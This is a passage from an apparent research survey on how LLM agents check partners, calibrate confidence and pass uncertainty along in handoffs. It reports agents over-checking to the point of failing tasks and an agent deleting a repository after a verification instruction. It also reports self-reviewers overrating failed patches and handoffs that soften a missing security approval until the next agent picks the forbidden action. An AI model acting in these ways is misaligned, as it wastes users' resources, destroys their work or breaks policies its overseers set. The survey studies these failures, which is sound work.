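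Models differ in how often they check partners they know nothing about. Without memory of earlier games, the three agents running GPT-5.4-mini made 1.9 checks per game in total, and those running Gemini 2.5 Flash made 6.2. A raw count of checks would therefore mostly measure how cautious a model is in general. To measure trust, Chen compares each model with a version of itself that has no memory of earlier games. If the version with memory checks less after a series of correct answers, the difference must come from what it remembers.

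### What a clean record changes

The table shows the average number of checks per game:

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

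When D was reliable, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by about 40% from a low starting point, but Chen reports this drop as statistically significant in one place and not in another, so the result is uncertain.

Most of the checks that disappeared had been aimed at agents other than D, which weakens Chen's interpretation of the drops as trust in D. Opus aimed about 24% of its checks at D without a memory (roughly 1.2 per game) and 12% with one (roughly 0.2 per game). D therefore accounts for only about 1 of the 3.5 checks per game that Opus dropped, and for less than 0.2 of the 2.4 that GPT-5.1 dropped. The agents seem to have learned that the whole team was reliable, or that their routine worked. One Opus agent wrote that earlier games had shown a "perfectly reliable coordination pattern". Checking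 less was still sensible in these games.

### After a failure

In one version, D was right for three games and then wrong in the fourth and fifth. Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game in this version, compared with 1.3 when D was always right, and Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2. These averages leave out the two games with wrong answers but include the three games before them, so the rise after the failures was probably larger than they suggest.

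When D was wrong only in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 ended up checking at a level between their two earlier ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it had without a memory. Sonnet checked as much as it had when D was always right, which doesn't fit Chen's general claim that an early failure keeps checking well above that level.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, the partner that had failed. The share of GPT-5.1's checks aimed at D was 7% without a memory and 48% after a failure in the first game. For Gemini, it rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at D, the share expected if they checked all partners equally. Concentrating on D is more efficient if only D makes mistakes, but the agents can't always know that. A volunteer's death doesn't show which part of the password was wrong, so checking everyone is reasonable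 until two different answers to the same puzzle indicate which partner made the mistake.

The two Claude models did single out D after repeated early failures. This is the share of their checks aimed at D under each schedule:

| Games in which D was wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 24% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |
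| 1, 2 and 3 | 59% | 45% |

Two failures in a row by D at the start made both models aim more than half of their checks at D, but hardly changed how much they checked overall. Both models made between 2.1 and 2.3 checks per game whether D failed once at the start, twice in a row at the start, or in games 1 and 5.

Chen concludes that clustered failures sustain suspicion far longer than the same number spread apart. An agent that only counted failures would treat both cases alike, and one that gave more weight to recent failures would be warier of D after the spread ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, because the failures in games 1 and 2 came before D had any good record, while the failure in game 5 came after three right answers in a row.

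The failures in games 4 and 5 were also clustered, but Opus aimed a smaller share of its checks at D in that case (27%) than when the failures were spread apart (37%). Part of the difference is that the 27% includes three games played before D had failed. Still, in the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D after the failures in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% after the early failures. For Opus, the timing of the failures may matter as much as whether they are clustered.

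GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D after the mid-game failures and 82% after the early ones. For Gemini, the figures were 43% and 21%. A good record therefore seems to have led Opus to aim a smaller share of its checks at D and these two models to aim a larger share, though each figure comes from only ten runs.

### Deaths from indecision

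Across all versions in which D failed, agents running GPT-5.1 survived 84% of the time and agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash survived 44% of the time. Random elimination after nobody volunteered caused 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths and 68% of the GPT-5.1 agents' deaths. The remaining GPT-5.1 agents died after volunteering a wrong password.

Combined, these figures show that Gemini's extra checks were a poor trade. In 100 appearances by a GPT-5.1 agent, about 5 ended in death from a wrong password and 11 in random elimination. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were fewer than 1 and about 56. Even if the extra checks account for the entire difference in wrong-password deaths, they saved between 4 and 5 agents in 100, while 45 more died because nobody acted.

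This is strong evidence of over-verification in this game, but the rules make checking especially dangerous. A check uses the agent's turn and a coin, and a life is lost in every round without a volunteer. Volunteers also take all the risk of a wrong password and get no extra reward, so an agent may hold back in the hope that another will volunteer. Chen's results don't show whether agents held back for this reason or out of distrust. If delay had no penalty and a wrong password killed the whole team, Gemini's caution might have worked much better.

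The ranking of the other models also depended on how often D failed. When D was always right, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins per agent and game, almost the same as GPT-5.1 at 3.80, while Sonnet scored 3.08. When D failed twice at the start, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 1.92 and Sonnet's only to 2.71. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest.

The samples are small: Chen ran each failure schedule ten times per model and the version with a reliable D five times, and describes the differences between models without claiming that they hold for other models. The game also has no calculated best policy, so the results can show that Gemini 2.5 Flash checked too much, since its agents kept dying as a result, but not whether Opus's 1.3 checks per game were too many or too few.

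### Problems with a known best choice

Chu and Huang do have a best policy to compare decisions with, because they state all the odds and costs in their 324 problems. They count a decision as right only if no other action has a lower expected cost over the rest of the problem. The problems cover 23 types of cooperation, including weighing conflicting advice, delegating jobs and replacing a partner.

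Chu and Huang ran seven models once on each problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the problems. The weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, got all three right in only 56.5%, although it got 81% of individual decisions right on average. An unreadable reply ended a run and counted as an error, so Qwen's result partly reflects trouble with the format.

The clearest evidence about checking comes from the 74 problems in which an agent can pay to test one of two partners, and one partner may be replaced later. Testing is the best first move in 42 of them and a waste in the other 32.

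| Model | All three decisions right, all problems | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

Across all seven models, agents bought a needless test in 108 of 224 cases (48%) and skipped a useful one in 21 of 294 (7%). In another 20 cases where a test was useful, they made a different mistake, such as testing the wrong partner. Sonnet and Gemini almost always tested, whether or not the test was worthwhile. Haiku often made both kinds of error, buying 21 needless tests and skipping 8 useful ones, so telling it to test more or less often would fix some errors and add others.

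Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free. All but one of the 108 tested the partner who was certain to stay. This makes some sense, because what an agent learns about that partner stays true for the whole problem, but often that knowledge couldn't change what the agent should do.

Models also bought tests that were informative but too expensive. In one problem mentioned earlier, an archive team decides whether to test a junior source of counterexamples. The test costs 0.30 and lowers later losses by only 0.046, so buying it makes the team about 0.25 worse off on average.

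GPT-5.6 Sol skipped this test, and the other six models bought it. Gemini 3.8 Flash then saw the source succeed and made the best choice in both remaining rounds. Someone reading its log would see a careful agent whose partner did well, and could not tell from the outcome that buying the test had been a waste.

### Reacting to evidence and reacting by the right amount

Models were also too cautious when choosing contracts. In one pair of cases, a partner has completed a job under a default contract, and the work has either passed or failed a quality check. The best choice is to keep the default contract after a pass and switch to a more expensive performance contract after a failure, because the performance contract can make the partner put in more effort. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract after a failure. They were right to choose more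 protection after a failure than after a pass, but each time they bought more than was worthwhile.

Chu and Huang built 36 such pairs. Sonnet changed or kept its choice correctly in all 36, but it made the best choice both times in only 31. Likewise, in Chen's experiment, a model that checks less after a good record is clearly responding to the record, but it may still be checking too much or too little.

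Sonnet readily ran tests, but it rarely gave up immediate payoff for information that came from ordinary work. In the 15 problems where the best first move has a lower immediate payoff but provides information that more than makes up for it later, Sonnet chose the move with the higher immediate payoff 14 times and Haiku chose it every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the more informative move.

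For seven of these problems, Chu and Huang also wrote a version in which ordinary work on the first job gives no immediate feedback, but the agent can buy an audit for 0.4. The payoffs and starting probabilities were the same, and buying the audit was the best first move. Sonnet bought it in all seven but didn't make the best first move in any of the seven original versions. It apparently recognises that an action can reveal something about a partner when the action is labelled as an audit, but not when it is a choice about how to divide the work. Such an agent could pay for a separate check without recognising that giving its partner a small job first would provide the same information.

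### When the model gets the exact probabilities

An agent may check too much because it misjudges its partner, or because it judges its partner correctly but decides badly. To separate these causes, Chu and Huang repeated 24 problems and gave the models the exact probability of each hidden state of the partner, calculated from the rules and the feedback so far. The models still had to choose what to do.

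The numbers helped only slightly. Among 396 pairs of decisions with the same history and a readable answer in both versions, 18 changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Haiku corrected six errors and made five new ones. Qwen had the largest apparent gain, from 12 fully correct problems to 20, mostly because it gave more readable answers. Only two of its decisions in the matched pairs improved. Most decisions were already right, which left little room for improvement. Each model did each version only once, so some of the changes may be random.

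Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, found a much larger effect with Qwen3-8B, a small model. In their task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can choose a box immediately or check one first, but each check reduces the prize to a fixed fraction of its value. Suppose the boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize. If each check halves the prize, the agent should choose the first box for an expected 0.6, because any plan that starts with a check is worth at most 0.5. If each check leaves 80% of the prize, the agent should check the first box and, if that is empty, the second, for an expected 0.74.

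Qwen3-8B followed the reference policy in 23% of the puzzles when the prompt left out the probabilities. When the prompt included them, the model followed the policy in 94% of the puzzles with reasoning turned on and 20% with it turned off.

The reference policy, as Ding and colleagues state it, sometimes checks too much. It has the agent check whenever the most likely box's probability is below the fraction of the prize that would remain after the check. If that fraction is 65%, the agent in the example would check and expect 0.585 of the prize, although it could expect 0.6 by choosing the first box without checking. The 94% therefore measures how well the model followed a rule that isn't always the best one.

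In the box puzzles, a model without the probabilities can't know which box is most likely, and this missing information accounts for much of the low score. In Chu and Huang's problems, models could calculate the probabilities from the rules, and they usually chose well without help. Telling an agent its partner's success rate may therefore help most when the agent can't work it out.

The gains were also smaller on tasks closer to real work. In one, Qwen3-8B had to read a data file of unknown format. It could test one feature of the format at a time or try some code, and each test or attempt reduced its reward. Without estimated probabilities for the possible formats, it always ran a test before trying any code, even when trying code reduced its reward less. Training it on a reward that included these reductions didn't change this. When it received the estimates, it sometimes tried the code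 first, and its average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240 without any training.

### Beyond a fixed list of actions

Chen's agents have to infer how reliable D is, while Chu and Huang tell their models the odds. Some models check too much in both experiments, so a lack of information about the partner can't fully explain the excess checking. Both experiments also show signs of misplaced trust. About a third of GPT-5.1's deaths in the escape room came from volunteering a wrong password, though some of those may have been reasonable gambles. In Chu and Huang's problems, the skipped tests were errors by an exact standard.

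These results seem to conflict with those of Shekkizhar and colleagues, who used more open-ended tasks and found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One possible explanation is that both experiments put checking on a short list of actions. An agent choosing between "test", "support" and "skip" is reminded that it can test, whereas an agent writing a legal memorandum has to think of checking on its own. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

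Both experiments also leave out much of what a receiving agent would normally use. Chen's agents see only who endorsed an answer, and Chu and Huang's models receive outcomes and test results but no work to judge. Neither group can notice that an explanation makes no sense or ask a partner how it reached its answer. Both groups also know the price of a check in advance, whereas a deployed agent has to estimate it.

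Coding tasks give some idea of how often agents check when nobody lists checking as an option, although there they mostly check their own work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that agents made a recognisable check after only 6.2 to 13.6% of their editing turns, before editing again or finishing. That isn't necessarily too little, because one test can cover several edits.

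Prompting these agents to check more had mixed results. One design sent the agent back to run and check its work when it tried to finish. On a set of command-line tasks, this raised Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy by 12 percentage points but lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. A check can also do damage directly. In one run, an instruction to verify led Qwen3.7-Max to delete a repository to prepare for another test. This removed a part the solution needed, and the agent failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

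Choosing where to check can save most of the cost of checking. In a preliminary study in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 76.0% of 500 software problems when a verifier compared alternative actions at every step, at 2.32 times the cost of running the agent alone. When the verifier compared actions at only 4% of the steps, the agent solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost of running alone. Nearly all the checks at the other steps were therefore unnecessary, like the extra tests that Chu and Huang's models bought.

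Agents may also keep querying a source after judging it useless, as *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes. When given twice the budget, Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters made 61 to 71% more calls without any gain. Because the agents' judgements of the source were accurate, the experimenters had the harness end the search once an agent judged the source useless. This raised the average success score of five models by 0.026 to 0.097, and doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer.

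## Measurements of whether an agent knows when it is wrong

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be right. In Chen's escape room, agents could judge this from a partner's record, and in Chu and Huang's problems, the rules gave the odds. An agent that receives one answer from an unfamiliar agent has neither a record nor odds to go on, so it needs a confidence score for that answer.

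### Five ways to get a score

The simplest way to measure the answering agent's confidence is to prompt it to state how likely its answer is to be right, from 0 to 100. The receiving agent can also ask a separate agent to review the answer and make the same estimate. Both methods work through any interface that returns text.

Another way is to read token probabilities. An LLM writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Suppose it writes a part number as three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their product is 0.32, and the cube root of that is 0.69, an average per token that doesn't penalise long answers. The 0.4 also shows that the third token is the least certain. But these probabilities measure how likely the wording is, so an LLM that has learned a wrong part number well will write it with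 high probability. A variant is to ask an LLM whether the answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token.

Software can also run the same request several times and measure how often the answers agree. This multiplies the computation required, and it is unsuitable if every run places an order.

Probing uses the numbers that an LLM computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record these numbers for answers they know to be right or wrong, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart.

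The last approach scores the agent's whole run, because a final answer can look sound even if the agent guessed partway through or never managed to run a test. A scoring method can look for signs of these problems in the run's log or in the token probabilities at each step.

| Method | What it needs | Available behind a commercial interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | A text reply | Yes |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Only for some models |
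| Repeated samples | Several runs | Yes, at several times the price |
| Probing | The model's internal numbers | No |
| Scoring the whole run | The log, sometimes with token probabilities | Only if the operator shares the log |

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) says the chat interfaces behind today's leading agents hide token probabilities. However, Zhang, Xiong and Wu obtained them for two older commercial models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026).

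Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. An agent that states 80% confidence every time and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.30.

Scores can have a low ECE and still be useless for spotting errors, like Agent A's uniform scores of 70% in the earlier example. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score based on a second model's token probabilities looked well calibrated but separated successes from failures little better than chance.

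### Estimates before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with results on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. Three models wrote patches (proposed solutions), and automated tests checked whether each one worked. Another agent, running on the same model that wrote the patch, then estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but couldn't run any code.

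| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before the task | After reading the patch | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was far above the actual success rate. The estimates would also have been little help to a receiving agent trying to pick out the failures, because their AUROC after the agents had read the patch was only 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude.

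Estimates made before the task gave slightly better rankings (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), although the agents had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution required the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the patch failed. However, with only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of the differences in ranking is statistically significant.

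Confidence fell during the work. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, the last of which was below its actual success rate. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. At three quarters, Claude's ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after the task, but its AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance. A supervisor that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful and failing runs at similar rates. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run.

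Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, a patch added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer found the change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the output and gave the patch, which did fail, a 25% chance. Reviews that looked for bugs took about 23 steps and cost $0.52 per task, compared with 13 steps and $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

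With the 70% threshold from the spare-part example, a receiving agent would have accepted 72% of the failed patches after an ordinary review and 45% after a search for bugs. An agent could get part of this reduction by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. For GPT, the search for bugs lowered the estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so it didn't help tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues got an ECE of 0.01 for GPT with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from raw scores to observed success rates. The corrected scores would be right on average, but they would still be nearly useless for choosing between patches because the scaling leaves the ranking unchanged.

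The search lowered the other two models' estimates more on failed patches than on working ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude. Their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64, respectively, though again not significantly.

Using a different model as the reviewer may not prevent overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both overconfident on average, about their own patches and each other's. GPT's confidence averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

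These results come from coding tasks, and the models tested now have newer versions. The reviewers could only read, and a reviewer that could also run the project's tests would have much better evidence.

### Confidence after a discussion

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* analyses debates between agents on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Each agent gave an answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100, then read the other agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations and answered again, usually for at most five rounds. Average confidence rose by 10.49 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.54 points in those that ended with a right one.

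Final confidence averaged 89.34 in the wrong group and 93.10 in the right group. If these averages cover the same debates, confidence started at about 79 and 88 respectively, and the gap shrank from almost 9 points to less than 4 during discussion. The faster rise in the wrong group may partly reflect the limit of the scale, since confidence in both groups rose by roughly half of the remaining distance to 100. The figures are therefore weak evidence that discussion favours wrong answers in particular, but better evidence that high confidence is a less reliable sign of a right answer after discussion than before it.

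Agents also became more confident after changing their minds, by 10.56 points in debates that ended with a right answer and 7.42 in those that ended with a wrong one.

The researchers conclude in an appendix that LLMs are poor judges of their own confidence and that no one should rely on them to calibrate themselves. Their main, milder recommendation is that confidence alone should not decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate. That recommendation fits the data better, because correct answers still ended with higher confidence scores on average.

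### When every sample is the same

Comparing repeated samples avoids self-reports, but it works only if the samples vary. Zhao and colleagues had agents generate each tool call five times, with a setting that adds randomness. For two models from a widely used commercial family, 94 to 96% of the repeated calls were identical, and agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62.

Agreement between repeated samples is a poor way to detect errors when the samples almost always agree. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, 70 right and 30 wrong, and all five samples agree on 95 of them. Those 95 calls get the same score whether they are right or wrong. Even if the other five calls are all wrong, agreement identifies only 5 of the 30 errors, and the AUROC is 0.58. A receiving agent that simply asks again has the same problem.

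Sampling worked better for two open-weight models whose calls varied more. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81 on these models, and the method Zhao and colleagues propose did not clearly beat it.

That method, Proxy Confidence, uses a second, usually smaller model to score the action. This model runs on the operator's own hardware, so its token probabilities are available even when the agent's are hidden. It receives the same input as the agent, plus the proposed tool call, and needs to generate no more than one token.

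It can produce several scores. One is the probability of "yes" when a prompt asks whether the call is correct. Another is the probability of the values the agent filled in, such as a part number or a quantity. A third corrects for values that are common whatever the request was:

score = log P(value, given the request) − log P(value, without the request).

Suppose a customer asks for 12 bearings and the agent orders 1. Since 1 is a common default, the second model might give it a probability of 0.3 when shown the request and 0.6 when not, for a score of −0.7. For 12, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.01, for a score of 3.9. The request makes 12 far more likely and 1 less likely, which is a reason to doubt the order.

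The gains over the agent's own stated confidence varied widely. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the yes-or-no score had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.788 for stated confidence. On NESTFUL, a test of nested tool calls, the best single score had an AUROC of 0.643, compared with 0.620. Pooled over five data sets, the yes-or-no score improved AUROC by only 0.022. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.598 for stated confidence, but the scoring model in that test was large.

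All the results are reported as AUROC, so they don't show whether the scores are calibrated. Computing a score took 123 to 159 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. The system can do this while the tool is running, but the second model still has to be hosted somewhere.

Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to errors visible in the call, the request and the tool's description. If the agent correctly copied a part number from an outdated catalogue, the second model cannot detect that the number is wrong.

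### Learning from past outcomes

If an operator has a record of past runs and their results, it can fit a score to them. Zhang and colleagues take the token probabilities from every step of a run and reduce them to 48 features, which describe how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, how the run starts and ends, and how long it is. A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of success. A version that drops uninformative features usually worked best:

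| Test set | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, whole-run score | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole-run score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved the most on HLE, but discrimination barely improved, less than on any other benchmark. Most of the calibration gain there must therefore come from lowering the confidence scores to match a low success rate.

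Calculating the score takes almost no time, so most of the effort goes into collecting labelled runs. Zhang and colleagues tested their method with 100 to 400 labelled runs. An LLM judge labelled the runs and agreed with human experts on 90 to 95% of a sample.

An operator that can retrain the answering model has another option, which is to train its stated confidence directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B state at each step how likely the whole task was to succeed. Part of the training reward was

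1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is 20%, stating 0.2 earns 0.84 on average and stating 0.8 earns only 0.48. The model therefore earns the most by stating the true probability.

On ALFWorld, the household simulation, this training lowered the ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward used. Hathidara points out that much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

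Confidence also became better at separating steps that led to success from those that didn't, though this improvement was smaller. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A control model trained only to use the right format showed no clear gain.

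Training mostly improved the agent's ability to recognise which tasks were too hard. Hathidara found that on ALFWorld, the trained agent was no better than the untrained one at telling successful and failed attempts at the same task apart. A receiving agent could use such a score to decide which tasks to delegate, but the score would be little help in choosing between two answers to the same question. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did improve the agent's ability to tell attempts at the same task apart, by 0.07 in the first three steps.

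Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs, which raised AUROC to 0.681 on ALFWorld, 0.722 on TextWorld and 0.850 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. Failed attempts tend to take more steps, so a late step is a sign of failure. After removing the effect of step number and output length, the trained model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811.

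Training on live tasks took 120 rounds of 24 attempts each, or 2,880 attempts per reward. After training, the agent needs only a few extra tokens per step to produce a score, and its success rate on ALFWorld stayed about the same. A buyer that reaches a supplier's agent through an interface can't do this training itself.

### Breaking success into separate claims

King and colleagues designed Confidence Reasoning Graphs for operators without token probabilities, labelled runs or the budget to repeat a task. The method uses only the text of one finished run. An LLM starts from the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims that must all be true. It then attaches evidence from the log to each claim and marks whether the evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. An LLM gives every claim a probability in a separate call, and the final score is the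 product of these probabilities.

For a spare-part order, the claims might be that the agent identified the right version of the pump (90%), that the part fits this version (80%) and that the order went through (95%). Each probability is above the 70% threshold, but their product is 68%. Unlike a single number, the breakdown also shows where a check would help most.

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (software problems), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) and SkillsBench (long tasks that require particular skills). They report that the method had lower calibration error on all three than asking an LLM directly, sampling ten judgements or using a second model's token probabilities. It also did best on a measure of accept-or-abstain decisions that heavily penalises confident failures. They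 do not make the same general claim about AUROC in their summary.

The best version costs $0.04 to $0.07 per estimate. That is much less than a bug search cost in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks and models differ.

The product assumes that the claims are independent once the log is known. As with a chain of agents, it is too low if errors tend to occur together, and it shrinks as the number of claims grows. LLMs' estimates are usually too high, so lowering them in this way could explain part of the better calibration, much as a uniform shift did for GPT in the search for bugs.

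### After a change of task or model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a score fitted on one set of tasks works on another. The table compares it with a score fitted on the new tasks themselves:

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE | ECE if fitted on the new tasks | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
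| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven other sets | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

The score transferred well between similar tasks, such as the factual questions in SimpleQA and HotpotQA. When it was fitted on MMLU-Pro and applied to HLE, it ranked answers just as well, but its calibration became much worse. A receiving agent could still have used those scores to decide which answers to check first, but it would have let through far too many errors if it had accepted every answer above a fixed threshold. Fitting the score on seven varied datasets gave much better calibration on GAIA, a test of general assistants, than fitting it on a single area.

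Calibration for one task can fail on another because success rates differ. In King and colleagues' data, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73.9% of the SWE-bench Verified runs and 41.8% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym runs. A correction that matched its average score to its SWE-bench Verified success rate would leave that average 32 points too high on EnterpriseOps-Gym, unless its raw scores were also lower there. Changing the model causes the same problem. Before starting the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 99% and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 64%, although their success rates were only five points apart, so the two models would need different thresholds.

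Training a model can also reverse how a confidence score ranks its successes and failures. Before Hathidara's training on recorded runs, the spread of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, both below 0.5, so it tended to rank failures above successes. A supplier that retrains its model could cause the same reversal without changing the interface.

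Proxy Confidence is less sensitive to a change of answering model, because the probabilities come from a second model that stays the same. Its yes-or-no score had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.77 for three models from two other families on a standard test of tool calls. It is more sensitive to a change of task, because on some tasks the most fluent values are wrong and a high probability is a sign of error. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise operators to use labelled examples to check, for each type of task, whether a high score indicates a correct answer or an error. Combining several scores reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one, but operators still need to run the same test.

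Confidence Reasoning Graphs have no fitted weights to go out of date, and King and colleagues report that the gains carried over to other agent frameworks. This makes them the best candidate of the four for a system whose tasks and models change often. But they need the log of the run, and a supplier's agent may return only a part number. The receiving agent can then use only the stated confidence, if there is one, and a second model's judgment of the request and the answer.

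## Experiments on passing confidence from one agent to the next

Even an accurate confidence score is useful only if one agent passes it on and the next agent acts on it. Most handoffs contain an answer but no score, and a written warning can become weaker as it passes between agents.

### How a handoff hides doubt

Suppose an agent has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the first query both times, so the next agent can't tell from the message alone whether the choice was firm or nearly a tie.

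Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* to explain what they call confidence laundering. One agent passes on an uncertain decision as a well-formed query, a completed data field or a fluent sentence, and the next agent trusts it more than it should.

In another of their illustrations, a question asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A receiving agent that looked up Zimmer's birthplace would confirm it but not learn that the question was ambiguous. To learn that, it would have to check the soundtrack credits, which it has no reason to do.

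Shi and colleagues also compared handoffs with and without an uncertainty signal, and report that the signal reduced overconfidence in every receiving model they tested. This is encouraging, but a uniform drop in confidence would also reduce overconfidence without helping to identify errors.

### Requirements that turn into advice

Doubt can also lose its effect even when the message still states it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent finds that a summary for a vendor can't go out because security approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that will follow later. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

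Sun and colleagues built synthetic office tasks in which an unmet condition ruled out a particular action, such as exporting customer data. They ran 1,296 episodes on six model configurations, and in all of them a reviewing agent had correctly identified the condition. A second model call then wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the original policy. When the handoff stated the requirement directly, it stayed binding every time and the last agent never chose the forbidden action. Other handoffs often weakened it:

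| What the handoff did | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
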